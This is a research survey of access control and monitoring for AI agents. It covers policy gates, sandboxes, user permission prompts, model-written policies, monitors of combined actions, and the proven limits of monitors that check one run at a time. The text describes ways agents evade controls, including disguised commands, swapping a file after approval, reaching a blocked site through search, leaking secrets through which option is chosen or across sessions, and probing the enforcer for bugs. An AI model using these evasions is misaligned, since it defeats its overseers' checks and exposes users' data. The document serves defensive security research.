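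A planner proposes an action, such as a command or a change to a file. A policy gate, an ordinary program with 17 rules, allows the action, refuses it or refers it to a human. An executor runs only what the gate has approved, and an auditor reviews the records afterwards. The agent cannot write to the gate, the rules or the records. As with any reference monitor, the gate's decision does not depend on why the model proposed the action.

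Jing reports that the success rate of 117 disguised attacks fell from 98.3 to 7.7 per cent, while 11.1 per cent of 54 legitimate tasks were wrongly denied. Disguised attacks are forbidden commands written in unusual ways to slip past a filter. For example, the agent might use a file's abbreviated name, or delete the file through Python instead of the usual command. Both groups come from a benchmark of 313 cases, which also includes openly dangerous commands, tampering with approvals and deliberate faults in the system. Jing left out five more disguised attacks because they could never have run.

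| Protection | Disguised attacks allowed, out of 117 | Legitimate tasks refused, out of 54 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 115 (98.3%) | 0 |
| Gate that checks the text of commands | 51 (43.6%) | 0 |
| Full system of gate, executor and auditor | 36 (30.8%) | 0 |
| The same with an operating-system sandbox | 9 (7.7%) | 6 (11.1%) |

Without the sandbox, the separated roles let through almost a third of the attacks, as the last row shows. The sandbox caused all six refusals of legitimate tasks, because it allowed changes in fewer folders than the gate did. With only 54 tasks, the true rate of such refusals could plausibly be between 5 and 22 per cent.

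The 7.7 per cent figure was calculated from a model of how the sandbox should behave. Jing also ran 94 of the attacks against the real sandbox. Of the 66 that gave a usable result, five (7.6 per cent) took effect. The two rates are almost identical, but none of the five attacks predicted to take effect was among the five that did. One of the attacks that took effect was a clear escape, in which the agent deleted a file on another disk that the sandbox should have protected. In a direct comparison over 88 attacks, 45 more ran with the sandbox off than with it on, which is better evidence of the sandbox's value than the similarity between the two rates.

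Jing counts an action as allowed whenever the gate asks for human approval, in case the agent can approve its own request. This strict counting may help explain why the complete system has a "false allow" rate of 23.0 per cent, or 17 of the 74 openly dangerous commands. The results should be better with a careful human answering the requests, but Jing notes that a model may also ask for wider access and that humans can be persuaded.

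For comparison, Jing simply told three models to ask for approval before doing anything dangerous and had them judge a sample of the same cases. Of 59 disguised attacks, Claude Opus 5 let through 53, DeepSeek v4.1 Flash let through 56, and GPT-6 Astra let through all 59. These counts again include any attacks for which the model asked for approval.

The tests also exposed faults in the gate's code that reviewing the design had not revealed. An early version approved the description of an action without checking the file that would run. An agent could get approval for a harmless file, replace its contents and have the executor run the new version. In two of seven such trials, this deleted a decoy file that Jing had planted. The gate now records a digital fingerprint of the file, and the executor checks that the file still matches it just before running it. Each approval also works only once,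 because another early version let an agent reuse old ones.

These results measure whether a system can detect a forbidden action in disguise, not how much harm an agent can do with permitted actions. The gate also does not track where data came from. If its rules allowed the email assistant to send mail, it would let the password-reset email go to the stranger, which CaMeL's labels could prevent. A developer could combine the two, using labels to control the data and a separate gate and sandbox to limit the planner, but someone would still have to write the rules. Jing's gate handles what a developer can list in advance, such as protected folders and dangerous commands, but whether a particular email should go out depends on what the user wanted from that task.

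## Whether least privilege can be stated for an open-ended task

A rule for that email has to come from the task, so somebody has to work out what access each new task requires before anyone can apply least privilege to an agent.

### From phone apps to agents

Android developers choose permissions from a fixed list, for a program whose purpose and code already exist. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that other people can check the choice by analysing the code to see whether the app needs those permissions. But Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025), in *Contextual Agent Security*, note that developers can abuse these permissions and that users may grant too many.

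With an agent, there is no code to analyse, because the model chooses the steps as it goes. The only statement of purpose is the user's request, and several plans may satisfy it. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, describe an assistant that prepares a report from an organisation's records. It could process the records locally or send them to an outside service. Both plans produce the report, but the second discloses the records.

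Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026) define least privilege exactly in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*. For a request *q*, let *T*<sub>q</sub> be the minimal set of actions that fulfils it. An agent exceeds its privilege if it takes any action outside *T*<sub>q</sub>. The definition gives no method for finding *T*<sub>q</sub>, which Ji and colleagues call "oracle-defined" and often unknown in advance. Zhou and Zhang's example suggests that there may also be more than one minimal set.

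### Two requests about one issue

Christodorescu and colleagues work through a small example on GitLab, a site where programmers keep code and track problems, called issues. A user asks a browser agent to "comment on GitLab issue 745 that we're done", and then to summarise the same issue. The middle column below lists the permissions the researchers give for the first request, and the last column lists those that follow from the same reasoning for the second.

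| Access | Comment on issue 745 | Summarise issue 745 |
|---|---|---|
| Open the page for issue 745 | Yes | Yes |
| Write in its comment box | Yes | No |
| Use the rest of GitLab or the user's browser session | No | No |

The agent should lose access to the comment box between the two requests. To write a summary, it has to read text that strangers may have written, and if it could still post, an instruction hidden in that text could make it publish something in the user's name.

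The software could clear the agent's memory and derive a new policy from the second request alone. This is secure, but the agent loses what it learned during the first task. If the agent keeps its memory, the policy has to change while that memory still contains text written by strangers. The table's last "No" may also be wrong. If issue 745 depends on another issue, a good summary covers both. However, the only reason to widen the agent's access is then a statement on a page an attacker can edit.

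### Rules that an administrator writes

An administrator can write rules before the agent reads any outside text, so instructions hidden in that text cannot change them. To change the rules, an attacker would have to deceive the administrator or take over their account. In SEAgent, a system built by Ji and colleagues, administrators label each tool and data source with security attributes, and general rules determine how information may flow between them. No attack succeeded in the researchers' tests, and the agent completed about as many tasks as an unprotected one. But the researchers assume that agents exceed their privileges only when hostile input prompts them to, so they did not test a misaligned model.

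Fixed rules fail when the actions an agent should be allowed to take depend on its task. Tsai and Bagdasarian gave an agent 20 tasks involving files and email, such as backing up important files. Under a rule against changing anything, the agent completed none of them, because every task required writing something. It completed 12.2 on average when the rule forbade only deletion, but nothing stopped it from forwarding confidential emails when a message told it to.

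*AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) offers a more precise way to write rules. Each permission pairs a resource with an action, such as reading the calendar for June 2026. AC4A works out which permissions each call the agent makes needs, and blocks the call if any are missing. In a demonstration, an agent with permission to read the June calendar could not read July's or add an event on 29 June. When it later booked a flight, it could not read the user's credit card details until the user agreed.

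Sharma and Grossman present case studies but no attack success rates. They say that AC4A only enforces permissions, and that the question of how to find good ones for a given task "remains open". AC4A's permissions last until someone removes them, so a user who lets the agent change one appointment also lets it delete another on the same day.

### Asking the user

The user knows the purpose of the task better than an administrator does, but can judge an action only by what the approval prompt shows. An attacker or a misaligned model can exploit this by making a harmful step look routine. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 reports of agents damaging files, gives the example of a prompt to run `python3 setup.py`. Approving this ordinary-looking command allows whatever code the file contains.

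Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without asking, often because they would otherwise have faced hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt did not explain what the command would do to the user's files. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. According to Yan, whose study is discussed next, *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) found that current systems often make users choose between repeated approvals and an automated review they cannot inspect.

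In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) compared three ways of deciding what an agent may do. The 113 participants, all from outside the software industry, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these were overreach, meaning they went beyond the assigned task, such as reading bank transactions to help with a travel budget. One group was asked about every action. For another, a model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the user. The third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

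| | Approve every action | Model reviews first | User's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach approved when the user was asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |

The reviewing model referred all seven overreach actions to the user, so in that group they went ahead only when a person approved them. The people who wrote their own rules chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which left most decisions for later. They then approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead. Their group's blocking rate was lower, but after correction for multiple comparisons, the difference was reliable only in comparison with the group that approved every action.

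Fatigue from too many prompts does not explain this result well. People who set their own rules saw fewer prompts than those asked to approve every action, and the study took only about 11 minutes. Part of the difference in approval rates may be a selection effect, because people who had chosen "never" for a category saw no prompts for it. Some of the overreach was harmless or even welcome. Of the people asked to approve every action, 88 per cent let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, although nobody had asked it to.

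### Policies that a model writes

A model can write a new policy for each request in seconds. In Tsai and Bagdasarian's system, Conseca, the policy model reads the request and some information the developer has chosen to trust, such as email addresses and file names, but not the emails themselves. Ordinary software then checks each action against the policy.

For example, Alice asks an agent to find unread work emails and answer any that are urgent. Conseca's policy forbids deletion and allows Alice to send email only to addresses at her company, with "urgent" in the subject line. The subject-line rule can miss its purpose, because it would block a reply to an urgent message headed "Server down" unless the agent added "urgent" itself, which it could do for any message.

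With Conseca, the agent completed 12.0 of the 20 tasks on average, compared with 14.0 without a policy. Tsai and Bagdasarian also planted an email containing a request to forward messages about urgent security flaws to an employee. Conseca blocked the forwarding in all but one task, where the user had told the agent to perform the tasks in urgent emails. These are early results from a small set of invented tasks.

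Conseca's policy model reads file names but not the text of emails, so a hostile file name might corrupt the policy, but hidden text in an email cannot. A policy model that is backdoored or misaligned could also write loose rules. Tsai and Bagdasarian assume that the agent is not malicious, though it may make mistakes. They describe two fundamental limitations. The policy is only as good as the model's understanding of what the user wants, and the model cannot predict steps that depend on information it is not allowed to read. If the user asks the agent to carry out the tasks in a manager's email, for example, the policy model cannot tell what those tasks are because it cannot read the email.

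*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) handles such requests by updating the policy as the agent works. In one example, a user asks an agent to follow the instructions in Alice's email. The first policy allows only a search for that email. Alice asks in the email for a summary of recent messages to be posted to Slack, so the policy model proposes adding the tools for reading email and posting to Slack. One of the recent messages contains a hidden instruction to forward the whole inbox to an attacker, and the policy model may then propose adding the tool for sending email.

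Progent controls these changes with a solver, a program that answers logical questions exactly. If *A*(*P*) is the set of tool calls that policy *P* allows, a new policy *P′* takes effect automatically only when

*A*(*P′*) ⊆ *A*(*P*).

Any other change needs approval from a person or a rule set in advance, so the agent's permissions can shrink without approval but not grow without it. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that hostile text in a tool's output may lead Progent to relax its rules. The solver prevents this from happening silently, but it classifies both Alice's legitimate request and the attacker's as expansions and cannot determine which one the user would want.

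Progent reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent on AgentDojo and from 70.3 to 3.9 per cent on ASB, another set of simulated attacks, while the agent remained about as useful as before. However, Shi and colleagues approved every expansion automatically in these tests, to represent a careless user, so the solver blocked nothing. The low rates therefore reflect how well the policy model, GPT-4o, resisted the attacks. The initial policy, without updates, had already reduced the AgentDojo rate to 2.5 per cent.

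The rate fell to zero when a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion. Shi and colleagues assumed that this reviewer was security-conscious and would reject a malicious address. Judging by Yan's participants, many users would be less careful, but only 6 per cent of policy updates needed approval, so they would have fewer decisions to make. Progent does not cover attacks that stay within the access a task needs, such as one that gets an agent to choose the attacker's product from several valid options.

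### What a click means

Progent checks calls to tools with clear names, such as one that sends email. A browser agent clicks and types, and a click at the same point on the screen might open an email on one page and delete it on another. *ceLLMate* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) reports that an agent blocked from going directly to a website reached it by searching for it on DuckDuckGo and clicking the result.

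Meng and colleagues address this by checking the requests that the browser sends to websites. Whatever the agent clicks, a change to the user's account has to reach the website's server, usually as a web request with a recognisable meaning. On GitLab, for instance, a certain type of request to a specific address adds a login key to the user's account. They propose that each website publish an "agent sitemap", which matches requests to actions such as viewing a cart or placing an order. They wrote one by hand for 51 GitLab operations. The website's developers or another trusted party also supply ready-made policies, a model selects the ones a task needs, and the user confirms them.

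ceLLMate blocked attacks from WASP, a set of prompt injection tests for browser agents, and added 7.25 to 15 per cent to response times. It would suit the GitLab case, because it could allow a comment on issue 745 and refuse other changes. But a request to post a comment looks much the same whether the comment says "we're done" or repeats something private that the agent read earlier. ceLLMate does not track where the content of a request came from.

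Even a simple spending limit is hard to express. The request that places an Amazon order does not contain the price, so ceLLMate has to read the price from the page beforehand. A limit of 50 dollars per order would allow two orders of 49 dollars unless the policy also counts orders.

Someone also has to keep the sitemap up to date. If it is incomplete, the agent keeps the access it would have had without ceLLMate. AC4A, which hides protected parts of a web page from the agent, similarly leaves visible anything its configuration does not cover. These choices keep websites usable, but they depart from Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of refusing any access that no rule allows. Sharma and Grossman consider writing and maintaining such configurations AC4A's most significant practical limitation.

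### Whether this is engineering or judgement

Much of this looks like unfinished engineering. Christodorescu and colleagues call for policy languages that let software work out how a new rule changes an agent's overall access. Progent's solver already does this for tool calls. According to *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026), a model asked directly for policies got fewer than one in six of 372 fully right, mostly because it produced no policy at all for valid requirements. A system that divided the work into steps did much better. Choosing a policy seems easier than writing one, and models selected the right ready-made policies for ceLLMate more than 94 per cent of the time.

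Formal checks can't establish that a policy matches what people want, though. *Reparo* (2026) generated policies for existing software projects, and the policy language's own checker accepted 99 to 100 per cent of them. The policies' decisions agreed with separately generated tests in 98.2 to 99.6 per cent of cases for the policy language OpenFGA, but in only 76.3 to 80.2 per cent for Rego, where decisions depend on more conditions. Models also wrote the tests, so some of the disagreements may be errors in the tests. Yan found a similar weakness in a model that sorted tools into categories such as spending and deleting. When Yan simulated a user who had blocked a category, the system failed to stop 14 per cent of the tools in that category.

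The opposing argument is that deciding what a task needs takes the same judgement the user wanted from the agent. To write a policy for the manager's email, a model has to read the email, work out what each request involves and decide which requests are genuine, which is most of the work of planning the task. Someone who doesn't trust a model to plan seems to have little reason to trust one to set the limits, especially if it is the same model. In Progent's main tests, GPT-4o both ran the agent and wrote its policies.

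The argument is strongest for vague requests. Setting limits often takes less judgement than doing the work. For example, someone who hasn't read issue 745 can still tell that summarising it does not require posting a comment. Progent's initial policies, based on the user's request and a list of tools, stopped most of the AgentDojo attacks. A policy model can also work without seeing strangers' text, and a person can read its rules before they take effect. These advantages help against prompt injection, but they help less against a misaligned policy model, which could leave a gap that looks reasonable to the person checking the rules.

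Training can improve an agent's judgement about access. In *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026), a trained agent acted safely in all 1,020 trials on kinds of task it had not met in training, while the untrained version did so in 689. The researchers chose the most stable of three training runs and acknowledged that their tasks lacked variety. The result suggests that a model can learn to use little access, but the user then depends on the model's restraint, a dependence the systems view is meant to avoid.

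A system can also refuse requests that are too vague. ceLLMate grants no access if a user asks for a coffee maker without naming a shop. If the user asks for one from Amazon for under 200 dollars, it can select narrow ready-made policies for Amazon and fill in the spending limit. This means the user has to choose the shop and the budget, decisions some people would want the agent to make.

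## Whether permitted steps can add up to a forbidden result

Even if a policy grants only the permissions a task needs, the agent may still be able to combine them into something the user never wanted. For example, an agent might be allowed to read a confidential file and to send email, but not to email the file's contents. A monitor that checks each request separately allows both the read and the email, because each is permitted on its own.

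Engineers have known for decades how to catch this simple case. A monitor that watches one run of a program at a time cannot catch a subtler kind of combination without also blocking harmless behaviour.

### Monitors that keep a record

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) describes a monitor for almost exactly the simple case. The monitor needs only one bit of memory, which records whether the program has read a file. Once the program has read one, the monitor ends the program if it tries to send a message.

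The rule works only if the monitor recognises every way of reading a file and every way of sending a message. Schneider warns that some ways of sending may be "buried deep within the bowels of the target". The attack that used ping to get secret keys out of Claude Code exploited a gap of this kind.

In *Bounded Agents*, Muruaga (2026) extends the idea to a list of forbidden combinations. A gateway outside the model sorts each tool call into a type, such as "read" or "send externally", and records which types the agent has used in the session. It refuses any call that would complete a forbidden pair. Muruaga proves that no sequence of allowed calls can then produce a forbidden result, under three conditions: every forbidden result requires at least one pair on the list, the list stays the same throughout the session, and the gateway handles calls one at a time. To produce a forbidden result,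 the agent would have to complete a listed pair, and the gateway would refuse that call. The list can also include longer sequences, such as reading a document, writing its contents to another file and sending that file to a colleague.

Muruaga tested the gateway on the assumption that the model was already compromised. In AgentDojo sessions, the test software inserted the attacker's tool call after the agent's first legitimate one. Attempts to send out data or money succeeded 75 to 100 per cent of the time without the gateway, depending on the kind of task, and never succeeded with it. In separate runs, the gateway reduced the share of legitimate tasks that the agent completed by 8.6 percentage points when a simulated user approved the steps that needed approval, and by 13.9 points when the gateway refused those steps.

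In another set of tests, the gateway blocked all 544 attempts to steal data. When Muruaga removed a single pair from the list, 39.9 per cent of the attempts succeeded. The list also cannot stop harm that takes only one permitted action, and 60.4 per cent of the 510 attacks aimed at direct harm succeeded even with the full list. An agent can also evade the gateway by reading in one session and sending in the next.

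Another weakness is that the gateway drops a forbidden pair from its list if the user's declared task explicitly calls for both actions. The email assistant has to read and send messages to answer mail, so the pair rule would not stop it from forwarding the password-reset email.

Tracking the data is more precise than tracking types of action. CaMeL and FIDES label data so that restrictions on a secret also apply to messages that draw on it. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a monitor that records which messages, tool calls and results came from which others, even across several agents. One rule can then block every flow from a sensitive source to an outside recipient. *LeanGuard* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that the monitor correctly applies its policy to the agent's history. In tests with five Qwen models, agents made at least 33 forbidden calls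 without this monitor and none with it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* names information-flow control as one of three mechanisms that should together eliminate "a large fraction of attacks".

### Secrets in pieces

When several agents share a job, no single message may contain the secret. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Deny Without Disabling*, give the example of one agent that contributes 12 and another that contributes 34, which a third agent joins into the access code 1234. A check that looks for the whole code in each message finds nothing. If *R* identifies the protected item in a set of messages, and returns ⊥ when it cannot, then

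*R*({*a*<sub>i</sub>}) = ⊥ for every message *a*<sub>i</sub>, but *R*({*a*₁, …, *a*<sub>m</sub>}) = *z*,

where *z* is the complete code.

The researchers compared two ways of reviewing the same proposed actions under the same policy. A reviewer that checked messages one at a time let through 413 of 480 forbidden actions (86.0 per cent), while one that checked the messages together let through none. Both allowed the agents to deliver 459 of 480 authorised items, so the second reviewer's better security did not come from blocking more legitimate work.

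The researchers divided the secrets so that each piece would pass the check, which means the 86 per cent is not a measure of how common the problem is. When models wrote the messages themselves from pieces assigned to them, an agent recovered a forbidden item in only 3 of 60 cases, and the same model assembled the pieces in all three.

Reviewing messages together can also fail. When Zhang and colleagues spread one record across as many agents as possible, the reviewer failed to identify it in 19 of 168 cases. All the pieces were present, but the records of where they came from did not reliably connect them. The system let those unidentified actions proceed. Blocking everything it did not recognise would also have stopped authorised work.

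### The calendar assistant

In all these cases, the run contains the evidence, and a monitor that collects enough of it can act. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a violation for which this is not true.

A user asks an assistant to find a time for a team meeting and allows it to share when they are free or busy. The assistant may not reveal why they are busy. Consider two possible runs:

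| | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Free slots | 10 and 11 | 10 and 11 |
| Reason another slot is busy | Ordinary meeting | Confidential interview |
| Slot the assistant offers | 10 | 11 |

Each message offers a slot that is free, so neither breaks any rule by itself. But comparing the runs shows that which slot the assistant offers depends on whether the user has a confidential interview. A recipient who knows this pattern can infer from an offer of slot 11 that the user has one. The assistant might have an innocent way of choosing between equally good slots, or it might be following a hidden instruction, and checking single actions cannot distinguish the two.

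The assistant has broken a relaxed form of noninterference. Strict noninterference requires that changing the secrets never changes what an outsider can observe. Let *O*(*l*, *h*) be what the outsider observes when a program receives ordinary inputs *l* and secrets *h*. For a program that does nothing at random, the requirement is

*O*(*l*, *h*) = *O*(*l*, *h′*) for all *l*, *h* and *h′*.

This would rule out any useful calendar assistant, as Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, points out, because even a list of free slots depends on the private calendar. Pandey and colleagues therefore let the message depend on an authorised part of the secrets. Call that part *D*(*h*), which here means which slots are free. Let *α* pick out the parts of the message that the policy covers, such as the slots it offers and any reasons it gives, and ignore differences in wording.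 The relaxed rule is then

if *D*(*h*) = *D*(*h′*), then *α*(*O*(*l*, *h*)) = *α*(*O*(*l*, *h′*)).

Runs A and B violate this rule because the free slots are the same but the offers differ.

### Why one run is not enough

Pandey and colleagues prove that if a monitor examines one run at a time and never raises a false alarm, it detects no violations of this rule at all. The argument takes three steps:

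1. The rule compares two runs. If there is only one run, the only possible comparison is with itself, and its message is the same as its own message. Every run therefore complies when taken alone.
2. A monitor that never raises a false alarm never flags a compliant run, so it can't flag any run.
3. It therefore misses every violation.

The problem is real, though it can look like a trick of definition. Imagine one assistant that always offers the latest free slot, and another that offers slot 11 only when the user has an interview. The first reveals nothing about the interview and the second does, yet both can produce run B exactly. A monitor given only run B must treat them alike, so it either wrongly flags the first assistant or misses the leak by the second. Access to the private calendar would not help, because the calendar is also the same in both cases. Pandey and colleagues prove a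 similar result for assistants whose choices are partly random.

The result builds on older theory, including Schneider's work on monitors that track a program's steps and stop it before it breaks a policy. Such a monitor has access only to what has happened so far in the current run. It can therefore enforce only policies of the form "every run *σ* passes the test *p*(*σ*)", where *p* depends on that run alone. It also can't allow a violation on the grounds that later steps might make the run acceptable, and it must be able to detect any violation after a finite number of steps.

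Policies that meet these conditions are safety properties, meaning they require that some bad thing never happens. Access control and the rule against sending after reading are both examples. Restrictions on information flow are not safety properties, because whether a message reveals a secret depends partly on what the program would have sent if the secret had been different. According to Schneider, monitors described as preventing information flow enforce a stricter policy that also rules out some harmless runs.

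The limit matters only when the policy leaves the assistant a choice. If the policy also requires the assistant to offer the earliest free slot, the free slots determine the answer, and an ordinary monitor can check it. But the user then loses any benefit from the assistant's judgement about which slot would be best.

### Judges, agents and a model that did not leak

Pandey and colleagues gave the calendar problem to nine language models acting as judges. They ran each of ten scenarios three times and counted the trials in which a judge blocked at least one step.

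| What the judges reviewed | Trials blocked, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Leaking runs, one step at a time | 0 for eight models, 3 for Kimi-K2.6 |
| Harmless runs, one step at a time | 0 for seven models, 2 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 1 for Kimi-K2.6 |
| An obvious hidden instruction to forward data | 30 for all nine models |
| Both leaking runs, side by side | 30 for eight models, 17 for Llama-4-Maverick |

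Kimi's three blocks probably do not show that it detected the leak, because it also blocked a harmless trial. Eight of the models detected little or nothing at first but caught every leak once they received both runs, so their earlier failures were not due to a lack of ability. But Pandey and colleagues report no test of how often the judges wrongly flag two harmless runs shown side by side, and a judge that flagged every pair would also score 30 out of 30.

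A real monitor would have to produce the second run by restarting the assistant with the secret changed. In *The Oversight Gap*, Xu (2026) tested whether models acting as monitors could tell if an assistant had answered one customer with another customer's data. Models that only imagined a second run were right 50.4 per cent of the time, which is no better than guessing. With a real second run and an explicit rule for comparing the two runs, they were right 90.0 per cent of the time.

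Some leaks are visible in a single run, for example if a customer asks for a delivery address and receives a blood type. Xu expresses this as a limit on any monitor that examines one run:

accuracy ≤ ½ + ½ *TV*.

Accuracy is the average of the monitor's success rates on clean and leaking runs. *TV* measures how different those two kinds of run look. It is 0 if they look the same, in which case the monitor can do no better than chance, and 1 if they never look alike. *TV* can be 0 for the calendar leak.

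Comparisons take more runs when answers are random. If the secret changes the probability of some answer by *ε*, a monitor needs on the order of 1/*ε*² runs with each version of the secret to detect the change. Detecting a shift of 10 percentage points takes on the order of 100 runs per version, and detecting a shift of one point takes on the order of 10,000.

Pandey and colleagues also tested agents doing the work themselves. Qwen3-30B handled a calendar task in which each disclosure was acceptable on its own but the total could exceed what the user had agreed to. It went over the limit in 22 of 60 runs. A guard that compared each action with the task's purpose only reduced this to 20. A guard that added up the disclosures reduced it to zero and blocked none of the harmless runs. Another model, Gemma-4, never went over the limit. This is the simpler kind of failure, which a monitor can catch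 within one run if it keeps a record of earlier steps.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not fail any of the tests. It never forwarded data in response to a hidden instruction (ten trials) or shared more than the user had allowed (another ten). In 80 trials of the scheduling task, its offers did not depend on the hidden reason, though that result is still compatible with a true leak rate of up to 3.7 per cent. A first analysis had reported a leak because the software counted a difference in phrasing, but when the researchers read the raw messages, they found that the model had offered identical slots in both conditions.

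These tests found no agent that leaked secrets through its choice of slot, but the proof shows that a monitor limited to single runs could not have guaranteed this result. The user was relying on Claude Sonnet 4.6 to behave well, and a later model might not.

### Blocking the message or hiding the secret

A monitor can stop the leak if its owner accepts that it will also block harmless messages. For instance, it can enforce Schneider's rule against sending after reading, which blocks every outgoing message once the agent has read anything secret. This stops leaks through the agent's choices as well as direct copying, as long as the monitor covers every way the agent can send information out. But the calendar assistant could then never offer a time, because it has to read the calendar first.

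Dongol proves a related guarantee for agents that read untrusted text. The proof compares an agent with a reference version that carries out the same plan under the same monitor but never obeys instructions in outside text. A disclosure counts as a leak only if the reference version would not have revealed the same thing. For example, suppose a stranger could get the assistant's calendar by asking for a meeting. If the stranger's email instead tells the assistant to send the calendar and a reset code, only the code counts as a leak.

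In a computer-checked proof, Dongol shows that an agent is secure in this sense if, by the time it first reads untrusted text, the monitor has permanently removed every tool that an injection could use. Removing the tools later is not enough, because a hidden instruction could take effect in the meantime. An agent that has to reply after reading an email can't do its job under this rule. Dongol notes that a monitor that refuses every call also meets the definition of security, so developers have to measure useful work separately.

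Tracking labels blocks less useful work and, according to *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, is enough to stop most practical prompt injections. But it does not stop the calendar leak, because the assistant copies nothing secret into the message. To prevent leaks through the assistant's choices too, the system would have to label every message the assistant wrote after reading the secret, which would again block almost everything.

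The alternative is to keep the secret away from whatever writes the message. Pandey and colleagues suggest generating each disclosure from the authorised view alone. One copy of the model could work with the full calendar and reply only to the user, while another received only the free and busy times and wrote the outgoing messages. The second copy's choice could not depend on an interview that appeared to it only as a busy time. This takes an extra model run and loses some useful judgement. For example, the second copy could not deliberately avoid booking a team meeting straight after a difficult interview, as a human assistant might.

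Hiding the secret also depends on finding every copy of it. *Subjects, Not Authors* (Lee and Lee, 2026) compares two ways of withholding protected fields in business records. The fields reached the model in all 105 cases when the prompt stated the restriction, and in none when software applied it to the tool call. But in all seven further cases where protected values appeared outside the named fields, those values still reached the model. A calendar could have the same problem if someone typed the candidate's name into the title of an ordinary meeting.

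### Lampson's confinement problem

This difficulty is much older than language models. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) posed it for arbitrary programs before Saltzer and Schroeder gave their example of a borrowed sorting program. Lampson required that a confined program be unable to leak information, but not that it still work.

Lampson distinguished three kinds of channel. Storage channels are places the program can write to and an outsider can read. Legitimate channels are outputs the program is supposed to produce, which may carry extra information. Covert channels, such as the program's effect on how busy the computer is, were not meant for communication. By these definitions, the calendar assistant's choice of slot uses a legitimate channel.

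Complete isolation would close all three, but Lampson considered it impractical. He also doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity. He observed that a leak generally leaves no sign, unlike a program doing its job badly, which produces wrong results.

Closing every channel may be impractical, so Lampson suggested that an owner could accept some leakage but limit how much information the channels carry. If the calendar assistant chooses one of *n* free slots, and software sends the choice in a fixed form at a fixed time, the choice carries at most log₂ *n* bits. With eight free slots, that is three bits per message, so a contract of 20,000 characters, stored at eight bits each, would take more than 50,000 messages. But one bit is enough to reveal whether the user has a confidential interview.

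An assistant that writes its own emails can leak far more information, because every choice of word or detail can carry some. Limiting it to a fixed form would prevent most of this, but would also remove much of what makes a language model useful for answering mail.

### What a reasoning model adds

These limits don't depend on intelligence. A ten-line scheduling script could leak the interview in the same way, and the proofs about monitors would apply to it unchanged. The limit of log₂ *n* bits also holds for both a brilliant model and a simple script.

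With the script, though, someone can get round the problem by reading its ten lines and confirming that the reason for a busy slot never affects the offer. Schneider excluded compilers and theorem provers from the limit because they analyse a program's code and can draw conclusions about all its possible runs. Odersky and colleagues' compiler does this for the short programs an agent writes. But if the agent has already read the secret when it decides what to write, it makes that decision inside the model, where the compiler can't check it. *PACE* (2026), which proposes limits on what an agent's tools may do, treats noninterference as a yardstick, "not a property we claim". Comparing an agent's possible runs requires an adequate account of how the agent chooses its actions, which the code of its tools does not provide.

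An ordinary bug may happen to combine two permitted actions in a harmful way, but a compromised planner can search for such combinations, trying several routes to the same result and learning from refusals. Lee and Lee list forbidden results built from permitted actions among the threats their design does not address. They think this one probably matters most, since breaking a goal into permitted steps "is what a planner is for". Muruaga's guarantee requires a complete list of forbidden combinations. In those tests, one pair missing from the list let two fifths of the data thefts through, even though the attacks followed a fixed script.

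Some of the strongest guarantees also exclude the behaviour that makes a model different. Dongol's theorem covers models that obey hidden instructions on a schedule fixed in advance, but not models that decide when to obey based on a secret or on how the monitor responds. It also doesn't apply to agents whose model chooses every call as it goes, because there is no fixed plan to compare the agent with.

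Memory makes the monitor's task even harder. Lampson's first requirement was that a confined program keep nothing from one call to the next, but many agents keep notes between sessions to continue long tasks or remember a user's preferences. An agent could read a secret in one session, save a harmless-looking note, and act on the note in a later session. A gateway that starts a new record for each session would not link that action to the secret.

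## Whether the enforcing software withstands a capable model

Even a monitor that works perfectly has these limits. Real monitors also contain bugs, and a model that is good at finding them may get past the monitor. Privilege separation assumes that the model can't do this, and splitting an agent into compartments also assumes that when one compartment fails, the others probably won't. Events and experiments in 2026 gave reasons to doubt both assumptions.

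### Why the enforcer should be small

A model may attack any part of the trusted computing base, which can be larger than it looks. If the email assistant relies on its mail tool to restrict recipients to the user's address book, the tool is part of that base, and a bug in it can undo the restriction.

An attacker needs only one usable flaw, and a larger trusted base usually contains more of them. Suppose it contains *n* such flaws, and the attacker finds each one with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance of finding at least one is

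1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

With invented values for *n* and *p*, this gives:

| Usable flaws | Weaker attacker (*p* = 1%) | Stronger attacker (*p* = 30%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 83.2% |
| 100 | 63.4% | Almost 100% |

Cutting the number of flaws from 100 to 5 helps a lot against the weaker attacker but little against the stronger one. Only a base with no flaws is safe against both. A small enforcer is valuable mainly because people might be able to remove every flaw from it or prove that none remain. Repeated attempts also raise *p*, and an agent can keep trying as long as someone pays for the computing time.

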